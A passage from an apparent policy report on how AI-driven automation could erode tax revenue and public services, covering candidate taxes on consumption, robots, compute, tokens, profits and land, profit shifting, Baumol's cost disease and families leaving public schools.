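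Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO has not agreed on one. A two-day General Council meeting ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. On 30 November the Director-General told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any negotiating area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

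The expiry has had little practical effect so far. *MC14 a failure to reach consensus*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that many countries have already ruled out these duties in other agreements, and that a government would need time to create the legal means to collect them. It would also have to find out what its firms were buying from abroad and how much they paid, probably from the firms' accounts or from the seller. A country outside those agreements can now put a tariff on imported AI services, but its firms would pay more for AI than their foreign competitors, and a seller with few rivals could refuse to absorb any of the cost.

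## Whether tax revenue survives automation, and which taxes could replace taxes on wages

The government in the earlier example taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits and other capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects less when income shifts from workers to the owners of machines.

| Wages, % of output | Tax from wages | Tax from capital income | Total tax, % of output | Growth in output needed to keep revenue level |
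|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | none |
| 30 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 23% |
| 0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 60% |

Each ten-point fall in the wage share costs this government 1.5 per cent of output, because it taxes capital income at half the rate it taxes wages. The income still exists, so even with no wages left to tax, the government could collect the same share of output as before if it could raise its tax on capital income to 24 per cent. Most of the dispute about revenue is therefore over whether governments can tax owners that heavily without driving investment away or losing track of the profits.

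### Forecasts for the US budget

Growth could improve the US federal budget even if capital owners kept all the gains from AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, start from an official forecast in which federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 30 years. In the most disruptive of their four scenarios, AI makes GDP 35 per cent larger than forecast after 30 years, many people lose their jobs permanently, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. Debt is then lower than forecast by 49 per cent of GDP. If workers in the richest fifth shared the extra income, debt would be lower than forecast by 94 per cent of GDP, and smaller relative to the economy than it is today.

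The two results differ because of tax rates. Households in the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9 per cent on their income, but Dynan and colleagues put the tax on capital income from AI at 15 per cent. They assume that half of this income comes from new investments that only just cover their cost of funding, and is taxed at about 10 per cent. The other half comes from existing assets and exceptional profits, and is taxed at about 28 per cent. The average is 19 per cent, from which they subtract four points for evasion. The Budget Lab at Yale also warns that a shift from labour to capital could reduce federal revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

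However, most of the improvement depends on public spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the mildest scenario, debt is lower by 39 per cent of GDP. Slower spending accounts for 30 points of that and higher revenue for only 2. Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be partly illusory, because Congress has kept defence and many other programmes roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. People who had lost their wages would also need more support. An annual payment of $15,000 to every American, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

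The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, is more optimistic. ITIF (2026) used a simple model to estimate how far labour's share of income would have to fall in a year before tax revenue dropped. The model starts with a labour share of 57 per cent and tax revenue of about $4.7 trillion. (Measures of the labour share that leave out the self-employed are lower.) ITIF concludes that the fall would have to be sharp, because the economy would be growing at the same time.

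Keeping revenue from falling in dollars is an easy test to pass when the economy is growing. Suppose that all revenue came from wages and that output in dollars grew by 4 per cent a year. The labour share could then fall from 57 to about 55 per cent in one year, or to 38.5 per cent over ten years, without reducing revenue in dollars. After those ten years, however, revenue would be a third lower relative to the economy.

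Price and Suresh (2026) are more pessimistic in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND. They compare scenarios that differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. With monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI companies sell at cost, cheap AI services could undercut many other firms, and prices and profits would both fall. Even if displaced workers found new jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to that of a recession.

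Dynan and colleagues and the RAND researchers differ partly over who would lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues leave out the tax lost when existing income moves from labour to capital, and suggest that it might be small if displaced workers were mostly low-paid. RAND expects them to be mostly high-paid. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, cites an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals most affected. Since AI is spreading fastest in work done at a computer, RAND's assumption looks more realistic for the next few years. If robots later replaced many low-paid workers, each lost job would reduce income tax by less.

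### Past automation in Europe

Earlier automation did less lasting harm to public revenue. *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2022) compared tax revenue in 19 European countries between 1995 and 2016 with each country's use of industrial robots and of information and communication technology. It controlled for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that affected all countries in the same year.

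Until 2007, those of the 19 countries studied where robots spread faster collected less tax. Income from both labour and capital fell, and most of the lost revenue was from taxes on capital. This doesn't fit the idea that automation simply moves income from workers to owners, where the state can tax it instead. Computers and software, by contrast, were associated in this period with fewer jobs but higher wages and higher total labour income. From 2008 to 2016, robots had no detectable effect on taxes. Tax revenue in the 19 countries averaged 36.4 per cent of GDP in 1995 and 37 per cent in 2016.

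Hötte and colleagues conclude that worries about public revenue are short-sighted if they rest only on the early phase of a new technology, because new kinds of work can make up for the jobs lost. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The study's later period began with the financial crisis, which makes the effect of robots hard to isolate, and its attempt to separate cause from correlation using data on trade in robots gave weak results. Europe's factory robots also left most service jobs to people. If AI could do those jobs too, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into, so the European record is a better guide to partial automation than to more extensive automation.

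### Why taxes on wages run out

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing wages. Let *s* be labour's share of income and *ε* the elasticity of labour supply, roughly the percentage by which people cut their work when the share of pay they keep falls by 1 per cent. In their model, the revenue-maximising tax rate is 1 / (1 + *εs*), and the revenue as a share of output is *s* / (1 + *εs*).

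Revenue from a tax on wages cannot exceed *s*, the share of income paid as wages. The maximum is lower than *s* because people work less as the rate rises, although scarcer labour pushes up hourly pay, which offsets part of the loss. With an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when wages are 60 per cent of income, 26 per cent when they are 30 per cent, and under 5 per cent when they are 5 per cent. As *s* approaches zero, so does the maximum revenue, even though the rate that raises the most approaches 100 per cent.

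On the same numbers, a government could collect a quarter of output from wages alone until their share of output fell to about 29 per cent. By then it would be taking seven eighths of all wages, and it would reach a political limit much sooner. The result also concerns revenue as a share of output. If AI made the economy many times larger, wages and the tax on them could still rise in absolute terms.

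### Why consumption taxes last longer

A tax on consumption would hold up better because owners of capital pay it too. Suppose a household has savings of 100 and will earn 200 over the rest of its life, leaving out interest. With a consumption tax that adds 25 per cent to prices, it can buy goods worth 240 and pays 60 in tax. The government could collect the same 60 by taking 20 per cent of the household's wages and, once only, 20 per cent of its savings. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in general, a constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax of *t* / (1 + *t*) on wages and, once only, on existing capital. If the household lost its wages, it would still pay 20 in consumption tax when it spent its savings.

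A constant consumption tax takes the same share of people's money whenever they spend it, but a tax on investment returns takes a larger share the longer they save. If savings earn 5 per cent a year and the government takes 30 per cent of each year's return, someone who saves for 30 years ends up with 35 per cent less than without the tax, while someone who spends the money at once pays nothing. Such a tax discourages the saving that pays for new machines. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer consumption taxes to taxes on the normal return to capital, which is the return needed to get an investment made. But some tax economists, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

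Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all other US taxes, because tax revenue is about a quarter of GDP and consumption is about two thirds of income. They pair the tax with an equal payment to everyone, so that poorer people gain overall. The rate would have to be higher if owners reinvested most of their income, as Binder expects in an automated economy, because consumption would then be a smaller share of output. If consumption fell to a quarter of output, the rate would have to be 100 per cent.

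High consumption tax rates encourage people to evade the tax or make things for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a tax on goods makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing by hand untaxed. Carvalho's car-factory family would be an extreme case of making things for oneself. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher rates on goods that people use together with untaxed ones, which for that family might mean the chips in its robots. They also accept that a government unable to raise its consumption tax any further should put some tax on the normal return to capital.

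Replacing wage taxes with consumption taxes would be politically awkward, because an unexpected rise in consumption tax in effect taxes existing savings. Pensioners who had already paid income tax on their earnings would be taxed again when they spent their savings. Countries with a value added tax could raise it in steps. The United States has no federal value added tax and would need to create one or rely on changes to its income tax.

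### Taxing AI that keeps its own output

Consumption taxes would fail under full automation, when little of the output reaches people. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of that case, an AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of it on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on tax revenue. Higher taxes now would give the government more revenue but leave less capital to grow and be taxed later.

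Suppose the AI entity's capital is 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. A 50 per cent tax on the resulting 120 raises 60 in the first year but leaves only 60 to grow, so revenue falls each year. A 4 per cent tax raises 4.8 in the first year, but the capital still grows by about 15 per cent a year after tax. From the fifth year on, the lower tax raises more each year.

The best tax rate in the model equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 per cent a year, so more patient societies should tax less and let the capital grow. The AI's productivity doesn't affect the best tax rate because of the form the model gives to people's preferences. With another standard assumption, that people care more about steady consumption over time, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 per cent for capital that grows by 20 per cent.

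These rates are higher than they look because the tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not only the income from it. In the example, the 4 per cent tax takes about a quarter of a year's growth, and an 11 per cent tax would take about two thirds.

Corporate income tax could provide the legal basis for such a levy, since it already applies to entities that are not people. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which nearly exempts the normal return, and that is the income a harvesting tax would have to reach. The model also assumes that the AI entity pays whatever the government charges, without hiding its capital or moving it abroad, so its result is more useful for choosing a rate than for judging whether a government could collect the tax.

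### The IMF's advice

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has become more worried about AI's effect on public revenue, but it still does not recommend a tax on AI. In 2024 it advised against taxes on robots or AI investment because they could hold back productivity (The National, 2024). It suggested instead that governments consider taxing excess profits and that they raise existing taxes on corporate profits, interest, dividends and capital gains (Irish Examiner, *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*).

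At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI's threat to jobs and taxes "a slow-moving tsunami" (*‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, The Irish Times, 2026). Three days later, she wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI might raise growth but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". She urged governments to re-examine their medium-term budget plans and to design tax systems that don't excessively favour or impede automation. The same article reported "no apparent impact on the job market" so far.

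Participants at the meetings debated taxing chips, computing power or the use of AI services, according to the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). Such taxes might protect jobs by slowing automation, but would delay gains in productivity and wages. In November the IMF again proposed no AI tax but said that tax systems must adapt (Mann 2026, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*).

Hebous and Klemm (2026) similarly argue in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* that taxes aimed at AI itself would be inefficient and that people would ultimately bear the cost, so governments should try to capture the economic rents of the digital economy.

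### Taxes on robots and compute

Many tax systems favour machines over workers. In the United States, the tax on the return from new equipment is only about 6 per cent, according to the official estimate that Dynan and colleagues use. Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 per cent. A firm might therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no better at the job, just to pay less tax.

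A robot tax is meant to remove that advantage. Irwin and colleagues list several versions, including a levy on firms that lay off staff because of automation and a rule that stops firms deducting the cost of automation from their taxable profits. Such rules are open to dispute over what counts as automation. A new firm that never hired anyone could also avoid the layoff levy, because it would have no one to lay off.

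Korinek and Lockwood also object that robots are tools for making other things, so a tax on warehouse robots raises the price of the goods that pass through the warehouse and discourages useful investment. They would tax robots that households buy, or robotic services, such as cleaning, that companies sell to households. They would not tax factory robots until full automation.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that a tax on machines that replace workers can encourage companies to develop machines that make workers more productive. This works only while people still have skills that machines can usefully add to. A robot tax might therefore slow the loss of wages during partial automation, but it is a poor long-term replacement for taxes on wages. Cutting payroll taxes would also remove the bias towards replacing workers, and would do so without penalising machines, but the government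 would have to find the lost revenue elsewhere.

A tax on compute, the chips and data centres that run AI, has the same drawback of discouraging investment. Data centres are easy to find, but a company can put its next one in a country without the tax. If the government taxed the number of calculations, more efficient software would also reduce the revenue. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to produce the same website code with half as many calculations. The tax on the code drops by half, although it replaces as much human work as before.

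### Taxes on tokens

AI models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and companies often bill customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a tax to that bill. If the tax is 10 per cent, a company that charges $1 for its model's output pays the government $0.10. The tax would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so an AI company could not avoid it by moving its data centres. It would apply only to AI companies with revenue above a threshold.

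A company might cheat by reporting too few tokens, hiding the tokens a model uses for reasoning, or billing for one model while running a cheaper one. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers, which run the chips, to check the reports in three stages. The provider would first compare the reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two checks, so for now the scheme would depend on the intrusive inspections.

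Some of this machinery may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, because ordinary sales records show how much money changed hands. Token counts matter more if the government charges a fixed amount per token. Revenue from a fixed charge would not fall when AI became cheaper to run, which is the advantage Irwin and colleagues claim over a tax on calculations. A percentage tax would lose revenue as prices fell.

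The larger problem is that Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting AI that businesses use. The exemption avoids taxing the tools of production, but a law firm that replaced its junior staff with AI would pay no token tax. The tax would apply mainly to services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription. For a 10 per cent tax to raise 1 per cent of GDP, those sales would have to reach a tenth of GDP. In countries with a value added tax, the law firm's private clients already pay that tax on their bills, so a token tax on consumers would add little except a higher rate on AI. Korinek and Lockwood suggest collecting such taxes through the existing system.

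Large firms could also run freely available models on their own chips, so no seller would bill them for using the models. Irwin and colleagues suggest creating an international register of advanced chips and fitting the chips with devices that record how firms use them. Both measures would take years to set up and would give governments detailed information about private computing.

Critics also fear that taxes would slow innovation. ITIF objects to any shift of the tax base from labour to capital because it could slow AI adoption and research. It notes that American semiconductor companies spend about 17.7 per cent of revenue on research and development. Irwin and colleagues concede that higher taxes can reduce patenting and influence where inventors and innovative firms settle. They would phase in the token tax only when AI was producing exceptional profits or growth. ITIF's objection is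 stronger against a tax on sales than against one on exceptional profits, because companies normally deduct research costs when calculating profits.

Another objection is that cheaper AI brings many new uses, as more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal in the nineteenth century, and a tax would prevent some of those uses. Irwin and colleagues reply that the tax could wait until AI had spread widely, and that the risks to workers and public budgets outweigh the benefit of lower prices. They estimate neither the risks nor the benefit, and call on economists to model how much of the tax companies would pass on to their customers.

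### Taxes on profits and land

When AI replaces workers and income shifts from wages to profits, a tax on profits captures that income more directly. ITEP, a US tax-policy institute, wants Congress to strengthen the existing corporate and personal income taxes, partly by ensuring that wealthy shareholders do not pay lower rates on investment income than other people pay on wages. In the example at the start, that would close most of the gap between the two rates. But if AI companies compete until they sell at cost, as in some of RAND's scenarios, there may be little profit to tax, and most of the benefit would go to customers as lower prices. A consumption tax works in both cases, which is a good reason not to rely on taxing profits alone.

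The ideal profit tax would take only economic rents, which are profits above the normal return on an investment. A government can come close by letting a company deduct the full cost of an investment at once but not the interest on its loans. At a rate of 25 per cent, a $100 million data centre saves the company $25 million in tax in the first year, and the government later takes a quarter of the income. The government has in effect paid for a quarter of the data centre, so it gains nothing overall if the investment earns only the normal return, but it receives a quarter of any profit above that.

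This is fair only if the government pays companies that make losses, which few governments like to do. Korinek and Lockwood add that rent is hard to recognise after the fact. If ten companies each spend a fortune developing a model and one succeeds, that company's profits look like rent but may be no more than the reward needed to persuade all ten to try. A very high tax on the winner could discourage the next attempt. Governments could avoid some of these problems by owning shares in the companies.

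Land is easier to tax because its owner cannot move it or produce less of it. Economists have therefore long favoured taxing the value of land without the buildings on it. Property taxes in OECD countries raise only about 5 per cent of revenue, and they usually cover buildings as well. Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on land and other fixed resources to matter more as wages decline. Their examples include radio frequencies, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and datasets that nobody can copy. Mineral deposits are less fixed than they seem, because companies look for more when prices rise.

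If robots make labour cheap, good sites for solar panels and factories could become much more valuable, which would raise the revenue from a land tax. The tax would also apply to Carvalho's self-sufficient family, which would still need fields and a factory site even if it never bought or sold anything.

A tax on land value would require assessors to estimate what each plot would be worth without its buildings. A farmer whose field had become ten times as valuable to a power company would also owe more tax without growing a larger crop. The government could let the farmer postpone payment until the land was sold, but it would have to wait for the revenue.

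### How profits cross borders

Companies can shift profits to low-tax countries, which they cannot do with land. Suppose an AI company's local subsidiary sells $100 million of services and spends $40 million to run them. It would ordinarily report a profit of $60 million and, at a 25 per cent tax rate, pay $15 million in tax. But if the group has registered its model in a tax haven, the subsidiary can pay an affiliate there $55 million for the right to use it. The taxable profit then drops to $5 million and the tax to $1.25 million. A loan from the affiliate has a similar effect, because the subsidiary can deduct the interest. Tax authorities can challenge a licence fee that seems too high, but a unique AI model has no obvious market price to compare it with. Price and Suresh list the transfer of intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries among the practices that the United States should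 stop.

In late 2025 the IMF ran a closed simulation in Washington with about 50 experts, including people from Google DeepMind, RAND and the Federal Reserve, according to InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. The participants saw the loss of office jobs as the main danger, because office workers pay a large part of the income tax in many countries. The IMF warned that countries that mainly use AI rather than build it were most at risk, which means most countries other than the United States and China.

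Suppose the invented tax rates from the start of this section apply to a country that builds its own AI. If wages fall from 60 to 30 per cent of output and the difference goes to local owners, the government collects 19.5 per cent of output. In a country that buys AI from abroad, the difference goes to foreign companies instead. If the government cannot tax them, it collects only 15 per cent, as much as the first country would collect if its wages fell to zero.

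That comparison assumes the foreign AI costs as much as the workers it replaces. If it cost much less, local firms and their customers would keep the savings, which their government could tax. A lower price would therefore shift tax revenue from the countries that sell AI to the countries that buy it.

A government can tax sales to its own residents no matter where the seller keeps its profits. This is the best argument for a token tax or for a value added tax that covers imported AI services. Neither is a customs duty, so both were allowed even before the WTO's moratorium on such duties lapsed. But a token tax that exempts business use would miss most of the spending that replaces local wages.

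A small country that taxed American AI companies might also face retaliation. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, and point out that the European Union passed its data-protection and AI laws despite American opposition. Those laws regulate companies but don't tax their revenue, so they are an imperfect precedent.

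Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax on corporate profits with higher rates for the most profitable companies. It would extend the OECD's agreement on a 15 per cent minimum tax for large multinationals. If a tax haven taxes a company's profits at 5 per cent, another country can collect the remaining 10 percentage points. If the progressive version set a minimum of, say, 30 per cent for the most profitable companies, they would save nothing by moving profits to that haven, as long as enough countries took part.

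A rate that rises with total profit would tax a huge company with ordinary returns more heavily than a small monopoly, and companies might split up to stay below the threshold. A rate that rises with the return on investment would target rents better but would be harder to measure. The United States would also have to cooperate or at least not retaliate, since most of the leading AI companies are American. Even then, a higher minimum rate would not guarantee any money to countries that only use AI, unless the agreement gave a share to the countries where the customers are. Without such a share, a tax haven could raise its own rate and keep the revenue, or the company's home country could collect the difference.

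## Whether people and firms would leave public services

Automation affects government spending as well as revenue, and it could raise or lower the state's share of the economy. Services that rely on people's time tend to become more expensive as the rest of the economy grows more productive, so a state that keeps providing them has to spend a larger share of national income. But AI could make private alternatives so cheap that many people stop using public schools, clinics and courts, and then vote against funding them.

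### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, the economist William Baumol (1967) divided the economy into two kinds of activity. In manufacturing, labour is only a means of making the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the maker can keep reducing those hours. In teaching or live music, people pay for the work itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and parents judge a school partly by the size of its classes.

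Wages in the two kinds of activity tend to rise together, because teachers and musicians would otherwise leave for better-paid jobs. If factory workers produce 2 per cent more each year and their pay rises by 2 per cent, the labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same. If teachers' pay also rises by 2 per cent but their classes stay the same size, the cost of teaching each pupil doubles in 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

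In Baumol's model, a country that keeps producing goods and services in the same proportion needs a growing share of its workforce in services as factories become more productive. That share is *KG* / (1 + *KG*), where *K* is the number of service workers per factory worker at the start and *G* is factory productivity as a multiple of its starting level. If a fifth of workers start in services, *K* is 0.25. If factory productivity then grows by 2 per cent a year, services need a third of the workforce after 35 years and half after 70.

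By then the country has two and a half times as much of both goods and services, so it can afford them. But if the government pays for all the services and labour is the only cost, taxes have to rise from a fifth of national income to half.

AI could weaken this argument. Baumol thought class sizes could not grow much "without a complete revolution in our approach to teaching", and AI tutors might be such a revolution. The cost disease also depends on rising wages. If AI displaced enough workers to push wages down, labour-intensive services would become relatively cheaper.

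### A model of automation and European budgets

The most detailed estimate of how AI would affect the cost of public services comes from Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. They start from a budget equation:

deficit = *E* − *T*ₗ*s* − *T*ₖ(1 − *s*) − *T*꜀(1 − *E*) − other items

Every term is a share of value added, which is roughly GDP before consumption taxes. *E* is spending on public services and *s* is the labour share. *T*ₗ, *T*ₖ and *T*꜀ are the tax rates on labour, capital income and private consumption. The other items are the remaining taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. The model holds them constant relative to the economy and leaves out interest on public debt.

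In the European Union in 2023, public services made up 18.3 per cent of value added and employees' pay made up 51.9 per cent. The average tax rate was 37.0 per cent on labour and 19.6 per cent on capital. Because labour is taxed at a higher rate, a fall in the labour share increases the deficit, as it did for the hypothetical government that taxed wages at twice the rate it charged on profits.

The model divides the economy into public services, which cover public administration, defence, education, health and social work, and a market sector, which covers everything else. Each sector has a range of tasks, and machines can do those below a threshold, initially for 20 per cent less than a worker costs. Bastani and colleagues infer from capital's share of income that machines do about 54 per cent of tasks in the market sector and 22 per cent in public services. AI raises both thresholds. In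 the model, firms can rent as many machines as they want at a fixed world price, all displaced workers find other jobs, and competition turns the savings into higher wages.

In the main scenario, the share of tasks that machines do rises by 5 percentage points in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. This is a large change, because the labour share has fallen by about 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades, and at that rate a 5-point fall would take 25 to 50 years. Bastani and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

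The effect on the deficit depends on whether the government keeps services fixed, with the same number of school places and hospital treatments, or lets them grow with demand as people become richer.

| Main scenario, EU | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output (%) | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| Effect of public-service spending on the deficit (points of value added) | +0.09 | −2.45 |
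| Effect of the tax base on the deficit | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

Nearly all of the 0.87-point increase in the deficit comes from the shift in the tax base from labour to capital. The labour share falls by about 4.5 points, and each point that moves to capital costs the government 0.174 points of revenue, the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. Cost disease adds less than a tenth of a point, because wages rise by only 2.8 per cent and the relative cost of public services by 1.5 per cent. The state's share of the economy therefore hardly grows, and the deficit rises because tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy.

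Public services could still grow by 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit, compared with the 11.3 per cent that people would want. If they didn't grow at all, private consumption would rise by 17 per cent while schools and hospitals provided no more than before, and voters might not accept that for long.

In this model, automating public services as well as the market sector widens the deficit further. If machines take over 5 per cent of tasks in the market sector alone, the deficit grows by 0.83 points. If they take over 5 per cent in both, it grows by 0.92. The extra automation makes services cheaper, but it also shifts more income to lightly taxed capital, and people want more services as the economy grows. Automating both widens the deficit more in every member state except the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where the gap between the tax rates is only about 7 points. In the main scenario,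 the deficit grows by between 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 in Slovakia, where the gap is 29 points.

The result is better if AI makes public-sector workers more productive without replacing them. When it helps teachers prepare lessons or doctors diagnose patients, services become cheaper, no income shifts to capital, and the deficit shrinks.

The outlook is worse if foreign investors finance all the machines that AI adds. If governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit then grows by 2.9 points, even if services stay fixed. The foreign owners pay no tax on the income from those machines, and they pay no European consumption taxes on it because they spend it elsewhere. If governments instead tax capital income in the country where firms use the machines, the deficit grows by 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 when they stay fixed. Where a government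 taxes capital could therefore affect the deficit more than whether its services follow demand.

Some of the model's other assumptions matter as much as its treatment of services. If firms cannot get more machines, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent. This makes public services relatively cheaper, and the deficit grows by only 0.47 points when those services follow demand. Cash benefits such as pensions, which cost 17.6 per cent of value added in 2023, could also change the result. If governments raised them only in line with wages, their cost would fall by about 1.5 points relative to the economy. That would more than cover the larger deficit, but pensioners would in effect be paying for the extra teachers and nurses. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another, so it leaves out any rise in unemployment benefits.

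In the model, which covers only partial automation, growth alone would probably not pay for the services people would want. Bastani and colleagues conclude that governments would have to let services shrink as a share of the economy, collect more tax or charge users. If public services fell short of what people wanted, those who could afford to might buy the rest privately.

### Exit and voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a service that is getting worse. Users can leave for a competitor (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people stay longer, which gives them more reason to complain.

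An ordinary business has a reason to improve when customers leave, because it loses money. A public service funded by taxes may lose little or nothing. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the managers no longer heard their complaints, and public money covered the losses. Similarly, a head teacher might face less pressure to improve a school once the most persistent parents had moved their children to private schools.

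A person who leaves a public service still has to pay for it, as does the firm that stops using public roads. But people who no longer use a service can vote to spend less on it. Busemeyer and Iversen (2020), in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*, model how this changes voters' preferences. In their model, everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same benefit, and *a* measures how much people value the benefit relative to their own spending. If the state is the only provider, everyone prefers a tax rate of *a* / (1 + *a*), which is 33 per cent when *a* = 0.5. Income doesn't change this preference because richer people pay more for the same benefit but can also spare more.

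If a person spends a share *p* of income on a private alternative and earns *r* times the average income, their preferred tax rate becomes (*a* − *p*(*a* + *r*)) / (1 + *a*). When people spend a tenth of their income privately, someone on the average income wants a tax of 23 per cent, someone on twice the average wants 17 per cent, and someone on three times the average wants 10 per cent. Private alternatives therefore make voters' preferred tax rates depend on their income, which they did not before.

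Busemeyer and Iversen tested this with a 2006 survey in up to 20 OECD countries. They compared pensions, which people can also buy privately, with unemployment benefits, which they mostly cannot. Where public pensions were not aimed mainly at poorer people, about 45 per cent of people with high incomes wanted more spending on them, compared with 66 per cent of people with low incomes. Where pensions favoured the poor, the figures were 62 and 69 per cent. Richer people were less opposed to public pensions that served mainly as a safety net, but more opposed to unemployment benefits that favoured the poor.

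Busemeyer and Iversen argue that this is because private insurance does not protect people against poverty. A lawyer with a good private pension may not want a generous public one, but may still fear ending up with nothing. On this evidence, private alternatives would shrink public provision to a basic level without eliminating it, and fear of losing work to AI could increase support for that basic level. But the survey compares countries at one point in time, so it cannot show that they caused the difference in attitudes. People who already disliked the welfare state may have been more willing to allow private alternatives.

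### What happens to the people who stay

Public spending can fall without the service getting worse. If 100 pupils share a budget of $1 million, each gets $10,000. If 20 leave for private schools and voters cut the budget by 10 per cent, the remaining 80 get $11,250 each. With a 30 per cent cut, those pupils get $8,750 each.

According to de la Croix and Doepke's *To Segregate or to Integrate* (2009), the effect of richer families leaving public schools depends on who has political power. In their model, richer parents who choose private schools vote for lower taxes and less spending on public ones. When rich and poor voters have equal influence, total spending on public schools falls but spending per pupil rises. When a rich elite controls politics and uses private schools, public schools get worse because nobody with power needs them. American states with more inequality have more private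 schooling and lower total spending on public schools, but higher spending per pupil, which fits the model. If automation weakened ordinary people's political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the departure of richer families would damage public schools more than it has in democracies so far.

Poorer voters do not always support more spending either. *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers* (Epple and Romano, 2012) describes a coalition of "ends against the middle". The poorest families, who use public schools, and the richest, who use private ones, both want lower taxes. Middle-income families with children in public schools want to spend more. If AI made private schooling cheap enough for those families, public schools could lose their strongest supporters.

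The American South provides evidence of what happens when many families leave public schools quickly. After the Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated public schools in 1954, white parents founded private schools to avoid integration. *Southern Academies* (Graves Williamson and Withrow, 2025) identified more than 650 of these schools in seven states. The study compared places before and after such a school opened with places that had none, and controlled for when courts ordered integration.

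Opening a segregated private school reduced public enrolment by 9 to 10 per cent. State funding for the local public schools fell by 10 per cent and local funding by 8 per cent. Lower enrolment explained most of the fall in state funding but much less of the fall in local funding, which suggests that local voters had become less willing to pay. Federal funding did not change, and total funding per pupil rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. The families who left did not gain academically. White children who were six when such a school opened nearby were two percentage points less likely to finish high school and three points less likely to enter college.

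This is better evidence of cause and effect than the international surveys, but those parents left for racial reasons and accepted worse teaching to do so. Families who left for good AI tutors might do better. School finances could follow a similar pattern, since many governments base funding partly on pupil numbers.

### AI tutors and the rest of a school

The best evidence that AI can do part of a public service's work cheaply comes from teaching. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 2,383 people who received AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. AI tutoring produced gains equivalent to those from expert human tutoring. One AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

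*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, run on Eedi's mathematics platform. Pupils with help from Google's model solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with only human tutors. The trial was small. It is evidence that schools can use AI tutors, but because it took place within ordinary schools, it did not test whether families could do without schools.

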